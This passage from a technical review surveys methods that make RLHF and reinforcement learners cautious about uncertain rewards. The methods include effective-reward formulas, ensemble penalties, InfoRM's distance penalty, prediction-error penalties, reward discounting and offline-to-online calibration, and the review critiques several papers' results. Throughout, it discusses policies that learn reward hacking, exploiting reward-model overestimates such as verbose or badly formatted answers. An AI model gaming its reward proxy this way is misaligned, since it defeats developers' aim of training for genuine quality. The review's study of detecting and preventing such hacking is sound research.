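Some training algorithms amplify the errors. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular one, has the policy write several answers to each prompt, then adjusts each score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise and useful answer scores 8. A long one full of buzzwords mistakenly scores 20, raising the average to 9. The adjusted scores are −0.15 for the useful answer and 1.66 for the long one, so training makes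 the useful answer less likely and the long one much more likely.

### One formula for several kinds of caution

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) replace the single score with a probability distribution $p$ over the answer's possible rewards. One way to get this distribution is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and weight their scores equally. The policy is still trained to maximise a single number, which they call the effective reward.

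They imagine an adversary who can replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$ but pays a cost that grows with the KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can achieve:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \right\}.$$

To solve this, let $C = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define the distribution $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(p/Q^*) - \beta \log C$. If we substitute this for $r$, the adversary's total becomes

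$$\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log C.$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore chooses $Q^*$, which leaves

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

Suppose three reward models all give answer A a score of 1, but give answer B scores of 2.5, 2 and −1. With $\beta = 1$, the adversary moves 93% of the weight to the third model. B's average score falls to −0.76, and the penalty for changing the weights adds 0.79, for a total of about 0.02. A stays at 1 because all three models give it the same score.

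| Rule | A | B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (the limit for very large $\beta$) | 1.00 | 1.17 | B |
| Effective reward, $\beta = 10$ | 1.00 | 1.04 | B |
| Effective reward, $\beta = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.02 | A |
| Minimum (the limit as $\beta$ approaches 0) | 1.00 | −1.00 | A |

When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty stops the adversary from changing the weights, so the effective reward is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, which is the maximin rule applied to each answer separately. In this example, the preference switches from B to A when $\beta$ falls below about 7.4.

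Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. It follows from expanding the effective reward as a series,

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\kappa_3$ a measure of how lopsided the distribution is. If the distribution is normal, every term after the second is zero and the variance rule is exact. Otherwise it is an approximation that gets worse as $\beta$ shrinks. B's scores have a variance of 2.39, so with $\beta = 10$ the rule gives 1.05, close to the true 1.04. With $\beta = 0.2$ it gives −4.8, although no model scores B below −1 and the exact formula gives −0.78.

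Variance estimates from small ensembles are unreliable. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. The estimate also depends on the divisor. The 2.39 comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by three, the number of models. Statisticians usually divide by one less than the sample size, which gives 3.58. With $\beta = 10$, B then scores 0.99, less than A. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the later terms are even harder to estimate.

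One weakness the pessimistic rules share with *Inverse Reward Design* is that the worst case depends on each reward function's arbitrary zero point. Human comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 3 to all of the third model's scores would not change how well it fits the comparisons, but taking the minimum would then favour B. Developers who use a pessimistic rule therefore need to measure every model's scores from a common reference.

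Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic counterpart, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises B to 1.89 when $\beta = 1$. It comes from a Bayesian argument in which an answer's chance of counting as optimal is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Averaging over the uncertainty then rewards answers that might be excellent. The case for caution therefore rests on the danger that the policy will learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, not on this Bayesian argument.

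Both formulas depend on the distribution $p$ having a large spread of scores where the reward model is wrong, and standard training does not ensure this. It records each human choice as a win or loss, so a preference that people hold with 51% confidence looks the same as one they hold with 99%. Hahami and colleagues suggest training on the degree of confidence instead.

### Uncertainty about the reward and distance from the starting policy

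Most RLHF systems already use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the fine-tuned model $\pi_0$. With a weight of $\alpha$ on this distance, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

and the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\, e^{\tilde r(y)/\alpha}$. Suppose the starting policy writes A and B equally often and nothing else, and $\alpha = 1$. If the reward is the mean score, the trained policy writes B 54% of the time. If it is the effective reward with $\beta = 1$, the figure is 27%. The distance penalty cannot make this distinction, because both answers are equally familiar.

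Now consider an answer C that all three models score at 2.5 but that the starting policy writes only once in a thousand attempts. The models' scores are identical, so there is no uncertainty penalty. The distance penalty still applies, because a policy that writes C half the time would be about 2.8 nats from the starting policy. This penalty offers some protection if all three models share the same mistake, but it is an obstacle if C is better than the answers the starting policy usually writes.

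Hahami and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal for simplicity, while noting that they play distinct roles. The weight on the variance is then $1/(2\alpha)$, with nothing further to tune. They present this as a principled default, but setting the two equal means that a developer who increases $\alpha$ to keep the policy closer to its starting point also makes it less cautious about uncertain rewards. Their paper is purely theoretical, so whether the default works in practice is still an open question.

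*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one that discourages steep gradients during training, rather than distance or uncertainty. In its experiments with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, reinforcement learning without any penalty usually improved only modestly on the starting policy. Periodically resetting the reference policy worked slightly better than the gradient penalty when the reward model was most accurate and reward hacking was less common.

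### Early tests with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in online training and in best-of-$n$ sampling, where the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A gold reward model replaced human judges. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they observed no decline in the gold score under the minimum or the variance penalty, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. The gold score did decline under the mean when 25% of the training labels were noisy.

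In online training, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced reward hacking, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. Both rules performed at least as well as a single reward model by the end of training at every KL penalty strength that Coste and colleagues tried.

Best-of-$n$ is a milder test than online training because it limits how far the chosen answers can depart from the original model. Their KL divergence from that model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 8.4 nats for 12,500 answers. Online training has no such limit unless developers impose one, so the policy can learn to produce answers the original model would almost never write.

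Training several complete reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead used a single network with three output layers. It trained a policy online against a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters and scored it with a gold model of 6.7 billion, averaging over three runs. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The network with three outputs largely avoided the fall and used less compute than three separate models.

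### Distance as the reward model measures it

Miao and colleagues change both the reward model and the penalty. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each answer into a short list of numbers. It is trained to keep information that predicts human choices and is penalised for keeping anything else, a principle called the information bottleneck. The aim is to discard features such as length, which may have accompanied good answers in the training data without making them good.

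They then compare the policy's compressed answers with those of the fine-tuned model. If $s$ is the compressed answer, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the fine-tuned model's compressed answers, the policy maximises

$$r - \gamma\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

The square root is the Mahalanobis distance. For a single number, it is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, so a deviation counts for more where ordinary answers vary little. In the experiments, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had much larger distances than other answers.

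Miao and colleagues prove that this penalty on distance from the starting policy is equivalent to a form of pessimism about the reward. A simpler case shows why the two can coincide. If a reward is linear in $s$ and we estimate it from typical answers, the standard error grows with this kind of distance, and it grows fastest in directions where the data hardly vary. Unlike a KL penalty, the Mahalanobis penalty lets the policy change its wording freely, as long as the compressed answer stays similar.

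All the main tests used online training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the full method's answers to each alternative's, using Llama2-7B on two sets of prompts. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Alternative | Helpfulness prompts: wins / losses (%) | Harmlessness prompts: wins / losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 6.4 |
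| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Ensemble, mean | 50.9 / 13.6 | 57.2 / 10.5 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 45.5 / 16.7 | 51.3 / 14.9 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 50.3 / 15.9 | 56.5 / 10.8 |
| InfoRM without a penalty | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |

The KL penalty improved results with the standard reward model on harmlessness prompts, where reward hacking was more common, but worsened them on helpfulness prompts. This fits the complaint that the penalty also restricts useful changes. The Mahalanobis penalty added little on helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone had already removed the visible reward hacking, but did no apparent harm.

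A better reward model still needed a penalty. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM without a penalty lost more often than it won against a standard reward model with a KL penalty on two of the four language models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With the Mahalanobis penalty, InfoRM won more often than it lost on all four.

The comparison with ensembles is less conclusive. The ensembles apparently ran without a KL penalty, although Coste and colleagues had found that online training needs a small one. GPT-4 was also used both to judge quality and to detect reward hacking, so the main results depend on how well its preferences match people's.

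Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a warning signal. They set a threshold distance from the fine-tuned model's answers that fewer than 1% of ordinary answers should reach, then measure the share of answers that reach it. This share stayed low early in training and rose sharply when reward hacking began, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

### Prediction error as caution

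Some exploration methods reward a learner for reaching states where a predictor makes large errors, because a large error suggests the state is new. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use the error as a penalty instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and subtract the network's squared error on a new answer from that answer's score.

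They tested the method only for choosing among sampled answers, not in online training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and an answer counted as good if it was correct. They had trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two sets contain harder problems, and many of those in BIG-Bench Hard are not mathematical. In each cell, the first figure is the best accuracy at any number of samples, and the second is the accuracy with 512 samples.

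| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the best accuracy by about three points. On the harder sets, however, it worked best to ignore the reward model and use the penalty alone, picking the answer with the smallest prediction error. Yu and colleagues explain that when problems are much harder than those the reward model was trained on, it tends to give high scores for superficial signs of quality. The penalty favours familiar-looking answers, and on these sets familiarity was a better guide. The result supports distrust of that reward model, but it is weak evidence for combining the reward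 with the penalty, since the combination did worse than the penalty alone.

Some of the improvement from the penalty may come from recognising the usual format instead of detecting errors in reasoning. The reward model ranked a long, step-by-step answer to a laundry question first out of 1,000, although the final figure was wrong and the answer was not in the required format. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. On another question, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

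The predictor's design also matters. When it predicted the output of a random network, as in the best-known version of the exploration method, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 samples never exceeded about 75%. Accuracy reached 81% when it predicted the reward model's representation instead. Larger predictors fitted the representation more accurately but worked slightly worse, because they also predicted it well for unusual answers and so no longer flagged them.

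Best-of-512 allows a divergence of at most about 5.2 nats. An online policy could diverge much further and might learn to write wrong answers that the predictor scores as familiar. Yu and colleagues did not test this. Their proof that caution improves on ordinary best-of-$n$ covers only a simplified linear setting.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach reduces an uncertain reward's influence on training. Pan and colleagues train a reward model that gives a range for each answer, and use a held-out set of ratings to adjust the ranges until they contain about 90% of the true ratings. During GRPO, they treat a wide range as noise and multiply the answer's adjusted score by

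$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ depends on the width of that answer's range, and $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$ is the variance of the group's scores after subtracting the average noise.

In the practical tip example, suppose the long answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The long answer's adjusted score falls from 1.66 to about 0.40, so training reinforces it much less. But the useful answer's score also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22. The method still compares each answer with the ordinary average of 9, which the inflated score has raised, so training still discourages the useful answer.

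The experiments Pan and colleagues report do not test their abstract's claim that the method reduces reward hacking. They measure how well the reward model predicts existing ratings on the half of the test answers where it is most confident. The model explained 54%, 79% and 98.5% of the variation on three datasets, slightly more than the 53%, 77% and 95.5% explained by the best earlier methods. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of online training to future work, and warn that the ranges may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the data used to adjust them.

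Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does test discounting in online training, but on grid worlds and simulated walking robots instead of language models. The learner keeps five estimates of each action's value and receives rewards from three simulated annotators. It divides the average value by

$$1 + \lambda\,(a\,\sigma_m + b\,\sigma_h),$$

where $\sigma_m$ measures disagreement among the estimates, $\sigma_h$ measures disagreement among the annotators, and $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ are weights. Division works as a penalty only if the value is positive. With a denominator of 5, a value of −10 becomes −2, so a very bad but uncertain action would beat a certain loss of 3.

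The grids contained harmful squares that appeared to offer a high reward. On a 10-by-10 grid, the cautious learner visited these squares 274 times in the last 100 episodes, 93.6% less than a standard learner, which visited them about 4,290 times. In a smaller test, a standard learner made about 16 visits. Estimating both kinds of disagreement without acting on them reduced this only to 13.5. Discounting by the learner's own disagreement reduced it to 4, and discounting by both kinds reduced it to close to zero.

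These results are weak evidence about real annotators. Singha programmed one annotator to give erratic rewards on exactly the harmful squares and another to mildly favour those squares, so their disagreement marked the harmful squares in advance. If real annotators all liked the same flattering answer, there would be no disagreement to flag it.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Another table gives 10 and 141 visits for the same grid size over the final 100 episodes. Singha reports an average gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns of the cautious learner, but the averages in the same table, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. The cautious learner's true return was better than the standard learner's −19.8, but still negative.

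Similar methods exist for image generation. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes one called GARDO, which is based on the observation that reward hacking often occurs where the reward model is most uncertain. GARDO uses that uncertainty to determine how to restrain the policy.

### Correcting the reward model during training

A penalty steers the policy away from answers that the reward model may have scored wrongly, but it does not make those scores more accurate. Several recent methods update the reward model as the policy changes.

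*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* alternates between training the policy and retraining the reward model. Each retraining gives more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to write. For example, if the policy starts writing long answers, the existing comparisons of long answers count for more. The method makes better use of old data, but reweighting cannot help if people never compared answers like the new ones.

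*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal activity that produces an answer. A small component learns from them in every training round, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole reward model. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the reward model trains on them before it supplies the rewards for the policy's next update. Both methods are meant to keep the reward model accurate on the policy's current answers. But neither the hidden states nor the answers contain new information about what people want, so an error in the original comparisons could survive every update.

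New judgements can supply that information. Hahami and colleagues cite a method by Xu and colleagues that sends an answer to a stronger language model when the reward model is uncertain. Developers could also ask people for judgements. In the earlier example, where the three reward models disagree about B, people could compare B with A. If they prefer A, retraining should lower B's two high scores. If they prefer B, retraining should raise its low score, which will shrink the penalty on B. Asking for these judgements resembles asking Regan and Boutilier's questions about an imprecise reward.

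A strongly pessimistic policy makes such corrections less likely, because it soon stops producing the answers that people would need to compare. Developers could avoid this by using the optimistic formula to choose which answers to show people and the pessimistic one to train the policy. With $\beta = 1$, B would then be the first candidate for comparison, because its optimistic score is 1.89 and A's is 1, even while training made B less common. This exploration is fairly safe for most answers, because people can read an answer without acting on it, but it works only if they can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good.

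## How much learning does caution cost?

When people compare a language model's unusual answers, they spend time getting information that a pessimistic policy would not have gathered on its own. Every approach to cautious learning imposes some burden of this kind, but they differ in who bears it and in how much the learner still fails to find out.

### What no learner can avoid

A purely pessimistic learner can lose the same amount in every round forever, because it never tries the better option and so never learns that it underestimated it. Optimism avoids this problem only if the learner can undo its mistakes.

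Suppose a learner has to go through one of two doors and cannot come back. In one possible world, it earns 1 at every step behind the left door and nothing behind the right. In a second possible world, the rooms are swapped. The learner has no evidence about which world it is in before it chooses, so in at least one of the two worlds it picks the wrong door with probability at least one half. In that world, its expected regret over $T$ steps relative to the best policy is at least $T/2$.

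Now suppose the learner can also stay outside for a reward of 0.4 per step. A maximin learner that cannot randomise stays outside and loses 0.6 per step for certain. An optimist goes through a door and loses either nothing or 1 per step. For both learners, worst-case regret grows in proportion to $T$, so no general regret guarantee is possible in worlds with traps.

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe two conditions from Ryabko and Hutter that exclude such cases. An environment is recoverable if the best policy is still achievable after any finite series of wrong actions. It is value-stable if, after any $k$ actions, the learner can return to the best level of reward in a number of steps that grows more slowly than $k$. A helicopter that can crash meets neither condition. García and Fernández conclude that a learner in a high-risk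 environment cannot avoid all harm without some outside knowledge. Some methods that estimate the probability of disaster must visit the bad states repeatedly.

Guarantees for worlds with traps therefore rely on outside help, and many also use an easier benchmark than the best policy. Cohen and Hutter compare their agent with its mentor. They also cite a 2019 result by Kosoy, which bounds the regret of a learner that has an expert mentor and a finite list of models, including the true one. In the door example, a mentor who knows which room is which can remove the whole loss with one answer.

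### Who pays for exploration

| Approach | Who supplies the missing information | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning with a mentor | The mentor, who acts in the learner's place | Whatever the mentor never tries |
| Minimax regret over reward functions | The user, who answers questions | How the world works |
| Optimism with a pessimistic safeguard | The learner, at the expense of anyone its trials affect | Whatever the safeguard forbids |
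| Imprecise models of the world | The learner, which tests the most promising hypothesis | Whatever a hypothesis leaves open |
| Penalties on uncertain reward models | People who compare answers, mostly in advance | The quality of answers unlike those they compared |
| Pessimism with a fixed dataset | The people whose past decisions and outcomes fill the records | The results of actions missing from the records |

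Regret figures leave out some of this harm. Suppose a mentor tries ten bad drugs before finding a good one. If regret is measured against the mentor's performance, the ten failures lower the benchmark and add nothing to the learner's regret, even though patients suffered.

The value of the helper's time also matters. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, a learner that asks for help about $T^{2/3}$ times makes 10,000 requests, while an optimist whose regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ loses about 1,000 units of reward. If a learner can earn at most 1 unit per step, asking is better only when the helper's time is worth less than a tenth of a unit per request. A doctor's time may well be worth more than that for a routine prescription. The comparison doesn't apply to a decision that could kill the patient, because the $\sqrt{T}$ bound assumes that no mistake is permanent.

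A baseline constraint instead spreads the losses from exploration over time, since the learner uses reward it has already earned to offset losses from later trials. Many practical algorithms add random noise to their actions. This is easy to program, but the noise is as likely to lead to a useless trial as an informative one.

### When the worst outcome never fades

One early experiment suggests that extreme caution can cost more than it saves. In 2003 Gaskett tested Q̂-learning, a worst-case method that Heger had introduced in 1994. According to García and Fernández, the method updates its estimate of an action's value by the rule

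$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left\{\hat Q(s,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\right\}.$$

The estimate can only decrease. Suppose an agent walks 20 steps along a cliff to reach a goal, with a 1% chance at each step that a gust blows it off. It arrives 82% of the time. If the reward is 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling, the walk is worth about 64 on average, ignoring discounting. But after a single fall, the estimated value of the step where it happened stays at −100. If there is no other route and the agent can stand still without penalty, it never reaches the goal again.

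Gaskett's test used a cliff world with random events of this kind, and the agent always took the action with the highest estimate. He found that the method's extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. He also tried a compromise, in which the value of the next state is

$$(1-\beta)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \beta \min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary learning. With $\beta = 0.5$ the agent was about as pessimistic as the Q̂-learner, but it reached the goal in some cases, which the Q̂-learner did not. A $\beta$ of 0.5 is already extreme. If staying on the path is worth 10 and stepping off the cliff is worth −100, a place at the edge has a value of −45 when $\beta = 0.5$, and its value is positive only if $\beta$ is below about 9%.

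This result is weaker evidence against Cohen and Hutter's agent than it may seem, because Gaskett's learners were pessimistic about bad luck and their own future mistakes, not about a lack of data. More experience makes a Q̂-learner more pessimistic, since it eventually sees every rare accident. But evidence can make Cohen and Hutter's agent less pessimistic, and its mentor can show it the way along the cliff. Designers should therefore make pessimism depend on something that data can reduce, unless the worst outcome is bad enough to justify avoiding it forever.

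### The lower of two critics

Deep reinforcement learning commonly uses a milder form of pessimism. In an actor-critic algorithm, one neural network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. The actor learns to choose whatever the critic rates highly, so it tends to find the critic's overestimates. TD3, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two critics and computes the target for both from the lower estimate:

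$$y = r + \gamma \min\{Q_1(s',a'),\ Q_2(s',a')\}.$$

The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the difference between them. Half the difference is also their standard deviation, so the lower number is again an estimate minus an uncertainty penalty.

Taking the lower of two critics' estimates can be too cautious in one task and not cautious enough in another, depending on how the critics err. Suppose that several actions are equally good, and that each critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The actor picks the action that the first critic rates highest. On average, that critic's estimate for the chosen action is too high by 0.56 with two actions and by 1.54 with ten. Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates for that action turns these overestimates into underestimates of 0.28 and 0.05. But the critics learn from the same data,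 so their errors may not be independent. If their errors are identical, taking the minimum corrects nothing and the overestimates remain.

Small penalties also accumulate. If the critics' disagreement lowers the value by 0.1 at every later step and the discount factor is 0.99, the current value falls by about 10. This does no harm if all actions lose the same amount, but if the critics agree about a familiar action and disagree about a new one, the actor avoids the new one.

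Random noise in TD3's actions provides some exploration, but it does not favour the actions the critics disagree about. Optimistic actor-critic (Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) therefore computes learning targets from a low estimate and chooses exploratory actions by a high one. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism* (Moskovitz and colleagues, 2021) starts from the finding that the best degree of optimism varies between tasks and during training, and treats the choice as a bandit problem. For each episode, the algorithm picks an optimistic or a pessimistic setting, and it learns from the resulting rewards which is currently more useful. Nauman and Cygan (2025) train separate actors for exploration and for computing the learning targets. *DROP* (Kobayashi, 2024) counts the last two methods among several attempts to keep the advantages of both optimism and pessimism without their drawbacks.

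An algorithm can also learn how pessimistic to be. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* proposes a penalty that is adjusted during training, based on an estimate of the bias in the critic's targets. The penalty grows when the targets are too high and shrinks when they are too low. This addresses the learning lost to caution, because the learner is only as pessimistic as it needs to be to offset overestimation.

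*Double Gumbel Q-Learning* gives the broadest comparison. Its algorithm sets the degree of pessimism with a single number. With the default value, the algorithm did better in aggregate than TD3 and another standard method, SAC, over 33 simulated tasks from four collections. Tuning the number may improve it further, but requires extra trials with each setting. The algorithms differ in more than their pessimism, so the margin doesn't measure how much learning is lost to caution. The aggregate also doesn't show which tasks needed more caution and which needed less.

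Kobayashi's algorithm avoids choosing a single level by training many critics, some optimistic and some pessimistic. A critic learns from the surprise $\delta$, the difference between the value it expected and the value it observed. Kobayashi replaces $\delta$ with

$$f(\delta) = \frac{e^{\beta\delta} - 1}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a good surprise of 1 counts as 1.72 and a bad one of the same size counts as −0.63, so the critic becomes optimistic. With $\beta = -1$, they count as 0.63 and −1.72, so the critic becomes pessimistic. The actor learns from the median of the critics' adjusted surprises, which keeps the most extreme critics from determining its updates.

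How a learner implements pessimism can matter as much as how pessimistic it is. In simulated control tasks, a simpler version of DROP, with different learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors, learned poorly because the errors of its pessimistic critics did not stabilize. DROP itself learned all the benchmark tasks, and Kobayashi describes its performance as at least comparable with that of the best existing algorithms.

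A critic stops changing when $f(\delta)$ averages zero. Its value estimate is then $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta y}]$, where $y$ is the observed value. For negative $\beta$, this is the formula Hahami and colleagues use for uncertain rewards, applied here to chance outcomes. Because this caution is about chance rather than missing data, the pessimistic critics stay pessimistic however much the learner practises, as Gaskett's did, but here the optimistic critics offset them.

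### From records to practice

Many developers train a learner on recorded data and then let it continue learning online. Caution is useful in the first stage, where the learner cannot correct an overestimate, but starting the online stage from the cautious values can cause problems.

Conservative Q-learning, a common offline method, lowers the estimated values of actions that the records do not support. Suppose a doctor's program has learned a good treatment with a true value of 50, but the method has lowered the estimate to −20. When the program tries a poor treatment worth 5 online, it switches to that treatment because 5 is higher than −20. The excess pessimism therefore causes useless exploration, and the program's performance drops before it improves.

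Cal-QL (Nakamoto and colleagues, 2023) limits how pessimistic the estimates can become. It trains them to stay below the true value of the learned policy but at or above the value of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the records. If the doctors in the records achieved a value of 30, the estimate for the good treatment should lie between 30 and 50. The program would then no longer prefer a treatment worth 5, but it would still prefer one worth 60. This "calibration" corrects the scale of the estimates and leaves the order of the actions largely to the offline method. The scale matters only once the program compares its old estimates with new results.

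How much online experience can good starting values save? In the worst case, none. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, published this result in April 2026. They study a learner that starts with an estimate of the value of every action, and let that estimate be wrong by at most $\zeta H$ anywhere, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and each step's reward is at most 1. They construct a family of worlds in which $d$ numbers describe each state and action, and prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of

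$$\frac{H^3 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

online episodes to bring its average regret against the best policy down to $\varepsilon$. The best algorithms that start from nothing achieve the same rate. With $H = 10$, $d = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is about 90 million episodes, ignoring constants.

The construction works because all the worlds in the family share the same starting values, which are nearly right in every world and so do not help the learner identify which one it is in. The theorem applies only when the required accuracy $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the error $\zeta H$. A learner may need little further practice if its starting values are already accurate enough. The extra learning is needed to reach an accuracy that the records do not allow.

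Li and Zhang also show when starting values do help. They assume that each value is either exactly right or wrong by at least $\beta$, and that no policy meets a wrong value with a probability above $\rho$ at any step. Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound for each action and relies on the starting value only when both bounds lie within $\beta/2$ of it. Everywhere else it explores optimistically. Up to logarithms, its bound on the number of episodes is the ordinary bound multiplied by

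$$\min\left\{\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta} + \rho,\ 1\right\}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, that is 15% of the usual number.

In one example, pessimistic pretraining learns the correct value of every action in the offline records and gives all other actions a value of zero. If every reward is at least 0.2, each zero is too low by at least 0.2, so the learner can detect the error after a moderate number of trials. This suggests that values set to zero out of caution may be easier to correct than values that are only slightly wrong.

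The saving is smaller than the example suggests, though, because the limit $\rho$ has to hold for every policy. If the records are missing one action in the first state of an episode, a policy that always takes that action encounters a wrong value in every episode, so $\rho = 1$ and the bound does not improve. It improves only if the records already cover nearly all the actions in the states that a learner can easily reach, which is unlikely if the people who made the records were cautious too.

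In Li and Zhang's test on a small artificial problem, the algorithm ended with 15.6% less cumulative regret than the same kind of learner without starting values. A neural-network version, tested on a simulated robot navigating mazes, reached final scores comparable to or higher than the alternatives. These gains are modest, and the designers also have to give the algorithm the value of $\beta$.

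### Does offline caution make reward hacking worse?

In the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that cautious training increases the danger of the later online stage. They trained the language model Qwen3-14B with Direct Preference Optimisation, which learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model. They used values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379 for $\beta$, which controls how strongly the method holds the policy to its starting point.

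They then trained each of the three models online to raise a proxy reward, the average score from three small reward models. The true reward was the share of school mathematics problems answered correctly. They divided each reward by its starting level, then subtracted the true result from the proxy result to get the Goodhart gap, named after the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The total damage is the sum of the gap over the periods of the run when it was positive.

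| Setting $\beta$ | Damage | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The most cautious model had nearly five times as much damage as the least cautious one. Sahoo and colleagues' explanation is that caution makes the policy's answers less varied, these narrower answers fall where the reward models disagree, and online training then exploits the disagreement. If this explanation is correct, developers who increase $\beta$ for safety are making their models less safe.

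The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. The paper gives a p-value below 0.05 for the rising trend, but three results can occur in six orders, so a perfect rise has a one in six probability of occurring by chance. No test of the order can give a lower p-value with three points. The paper also reports no error bars, although its recommended protocol includes standard errors over at least three runs per setting.

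The design also varies the offline stage and the online penalty together. During online training, a penalty kept each policy near its own starting point. The penalty's strength was proportional to $\beta$, with an adjustment for how far the policy had moved, and $\beta$ was 7.7 times as large at the highest setting as at the lowest. The difference in damage could therefore come from the offline stage, the online penalty or both.

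The damage measure is also a problem because it ignores negative gaps, and the gap was negative most of the time. By the paper's definition, a negative gap means that the proxy had risen less than the true reward, relative to their starting levels. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as the opposite, a sign that the proxy overestimates performance. For the least cautious model, the gap fell as low as −3 million.

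A number that large probably comes from the division. The formula adds about 0.0000001 to the starting level to avoid dividing by zero, so if the first test had no correct answers and a later one had 36% correct, the gap would be about −3 million. Two models with different luck in the first test would then have damage figures on different scales.

The measurements don't fit the explanation either. Before online training, the three models' entropy, a measure of how varied their output is, was between 0.81 and 0.82. During training, the most cautious model gained a little entropy and the least cautious one lost a little. The cautious model's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data. Disagreement between the reward models did rise with $\beta$, but mostly between the low and middle settings, whereas the damage rose mostly between the middle and high ones.

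The paper's theory doesn't help either, because one of its propositions contradicts its own proof. The proposition states that entropy falls or stays the same as $\beta$ increases, but the proof concludes that it rises or stays the same. Even that conclusion holds only if the starting policy gives every answer the same probability, because the calculation leaves out a term for that policy. Intuitively, a higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its varied starting point and stops it from concentrating on a few high-scoring answers.

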